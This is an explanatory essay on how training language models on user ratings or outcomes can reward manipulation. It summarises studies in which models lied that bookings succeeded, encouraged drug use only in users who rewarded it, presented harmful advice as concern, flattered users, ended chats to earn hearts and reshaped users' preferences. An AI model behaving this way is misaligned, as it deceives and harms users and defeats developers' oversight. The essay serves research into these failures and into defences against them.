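The available evidence comes from models trained on people's approval, which is much quicker to collect than later outcomes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, some users gave a thumbs down if they were told about the error, so the model learned to tell them their trip was booked. Other users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

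In one version, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. When one of these models wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer checking the reasoning for bad intent might find what looked like concern for the user.

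Williams and colleagues wrote the weaknesses into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that training can exploit such weaknesses but not how many people have them. Later work found milder effects of the same kind. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, each by two methods, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the models produced more misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content than before training, despite instructions to stay truthful. Many of the increases were small. For example, one model misdescribed products in 2.6% of its sales pitches, up from 2.3%.

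Something similar has happened with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and people who tried it in a small live test liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the company had also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past chats.

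Training can reinforce only what a model already does some of the time, and assistants already do several of the things that could raise the score without helping the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for such harm, the highest share of any topic. Summaries of the worst ones describe Claude scripting romantic messages word for word, with manipulation tactics and instructions to "wait 3-4 hours". In others, Claude called partners narcissistic and told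 users to "block them".

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when people had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its judgements in ways they often regretted. This supports asking people for another rating once they know how things turned out. But people who had come to believe something false still gave a higher share of thumbs up than average, so a later rating helps only if they have noticed the harm.

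These ratings cover whole conversations, so they don't show that people would have chosen the worse of two replies. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented prompts, using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies. The model did not strongly favour or avoid disempowering replies. The study did not measure skill at handling conflict, and its definition of disempowerment counts the loss of a skill only if people need that skill to see clearly or act on their values.

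### Why a good predictor can fail after training

Developers might hope to avoid this with a reward model that predicts the outcome accurately. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tried this with the heart emojis that users sometimes add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, so hearts seemed a reasonable proxy for satisfaction.

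The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and checked it on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts. Its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate of hearts. The team then trained the chatbot on those predictions and on rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
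|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (comparison) | (comparison) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. At the higher weight, the chatbot said goodbye to people who were still talking. Both trained versions also ended replies with a question about half as often. Some of those questions only offered further help, but an assistant that stops asking questions may not learn that Ruth kept quiet about the bill for six weeks. Hearts increased most in conversations such as role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

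The reward model correctly predicted that these changes would bring more hearts. But more hearts no longer meant more helpful replies, at least by the team's own helpfulness score.

A little arithmetic shows how a correlation as high as 0.95 can collapse. Suppose an assistant's score is the sum of two unrelated parts, its effect on users' skill and what we might call gloss, meaning anything that raises the score without raising skill. The correlation between score and skill is then

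r = spread of skill / √(spread of skill² + spread of gloss²)

Existing assistants might differ by 0.20 in their effect on skill and by only 0.06 in gloss, because nobody has tried to increase gloss. That gives r = 0.96. If the many new versions tried during training differ by 0.60 in gloss but still by 0.20 in skill, r falls to 0.32. If skill and gloss both follow bell curves, skill then accounts on average for only 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.60²), or 10%, of any rise in the score. If the gloss also takes up time that users would have spent practising, their skill can fall.

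A surrogate index has the same weakness, because a sentence that considerate people tend to use predicts very little about later outcomes once an assistant suggests it to everyone. Developers could collect new outcomes after each round of training and refit the index, but each round would then take months.

### When the assistant can change what Ruth wants

So far the outcome itself has stayed fixed, and the assistant has found a way around it. But an assistant that talks to Ruth every week can also change what she counts as a good outcome. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues set out a theory of this problem. Ordinary training assumes one fixed reward function, R, which scores every action. They add a symbol, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change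 it. If the person judges each action at the time, the system maximises

total reward = R(first action, judged by θ₀) + R(second action, judged by θ₁) + …

In September, Ruth wants to learn to raise problems with people, so she would give a score of −1 to advice to avoid Callum. Suppose that by the second week the assistant has persuaded her that avoiding difficult people is a form of self-respect, and she scores the same advice +1 every week from then on. Her scores over 12 weeks total −1 + 11 = 10, compared with 6 for honest coaching that she scores 0.5 each week. By her September standards, the advice to avoid Callum would total −12.

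Judging the assistant over a shorter period doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence the user. It rules out influence that takes weeks to raise the score, but it also hides delayed harms, which is why a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait. Training on later outcomes lengthens the period. An assistant would then score lower for flattery that pleases Ruth tonight and spoils her Christmas, but it would also have three months to change her idea of a good Christmas.

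Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and find a serious flaw in each. Judging by Ruth's wishes at the start gives the assistant a reason to hold her to views she might sensibly outgrow. If her wishes at the end count instead, the assistant is free to change them along the way. Another rule uses the wishes she would have had without the assistant, which rules out helping her develop better ones. The most cautious rule permits only behaviour that every possible version of Ruth would find at least as good as having no assistant, and in some of their examples the only behaviour it permits is doing nothing.

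Scoring a filmed argument avoids part of this problem, because the coders' marks don't depend on what Ruth has come to want. Someone other than Ruth then has to choose the standard, which is a good reason to keep it modest. A model could still raise her scores for satisfaction and progress towards her own goals by changing what she wants. A system that learns her preferences over a long period could shift them gradually towards whatever suits its owner, which *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls "preference laundering".

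### Testing the defences

The most useful defence is to keep at least one good measure out of training. In the invented case, developers who checked the filmed argument would have seen the fall in skill. But the withheld measure has to cover something the training signal misses. OpenAI's live test mostly showed whether people liked the update, which was close to what the new reward measured. It had no release test for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues found that mixing ordinary safety data into training improved their models' results on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but the therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour.

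*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both whether an AI uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change as a result. Researchers could base a better check on this approach, but they would have to adapt it to quarrels because the paper's experiments dealt with public policy, finance and health.

Even a good withheld measure becomes less reliable with use, because the more assistants developers compare on it, the more luck inflates the best score. An average can also miss harm to a few people. If an assistant lowers the skill of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by 0.02 standard deviations, far too little for a trial with 400 people per group to detect. Developers would also need to read conversations with the users who seem easiest to sway.

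Reports from partners who don't know about the assistant don't depend on Ruth's inflated opinion of herself. They can also reveal pressure, provided that researchers ask in private whether she threatened anyone, rather than only asking for a rating. But they are poor at detecting avoidance, since Callum would be happy with a flatmate who never mentioned the bill. They also leave out relationships that ended, unless researchers contact those people too.

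Changing the test scenarios makes memorised phrases less useful. A new character might answer Ruth's favourite sentence with "Don't talk to me like a therapist", and she would have to think of something else. New scenarios don't help if the AI scorer gives high marks to polite, fluent wording in any dispute. To address that, human coders need to score a sample of responses, and the final test should use a different scorer from the one used in training.

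Combining measures works best when cheating on one worsens the result on another. Avoiding conflict means Ruth quarrels less, but she also raises what is bothering her less often, so developers could count both. Adding the results up is risky because a large gain in one can hide a loss in another. If the developers in the invented case had judged the assistant by the worst of its four results, its score would have fallen from 0.05 to −0.10 instead of rising from 0.11 to 0.46. Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also very helpful. Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, with separate targets for support and truthfulness.

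Extra checks can also push a model towards subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began discouraging people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Whatever combination of measures is used, an assistant can raise its average score by losing the users who would score worst. As in a trial, developers have to follow up everyone who started. They also have to count a missing result as a bad one rather than as zero, because with zero the average still rises when someone who would have scored −0.5 drops out.

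The last defence is to limit how far training can change the model. Developers commonly subtract a penalty:

adjusted reward = reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance, known as the KL divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the model's replies have changed, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Han and colleagues used such a penalty and also varied the weight on hearts. At the lower weight they saw no repeated goodbyes, but "bye" became nearly three times as common and helpfulness fell by 4%. The penalty reduces every sort of gaming a little, but it also limits real improvement. It protects small groups poorly, because the penalty is the same for a shift of 10 units in 2% of conversations as for a shift of 0.2 units in all of them.

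Developers could raise the weight on later outcomes in small steps and stop when the withheld measure no longer improves. But if that measure comes from an argument filmed months later, each step would take as long as a trial.
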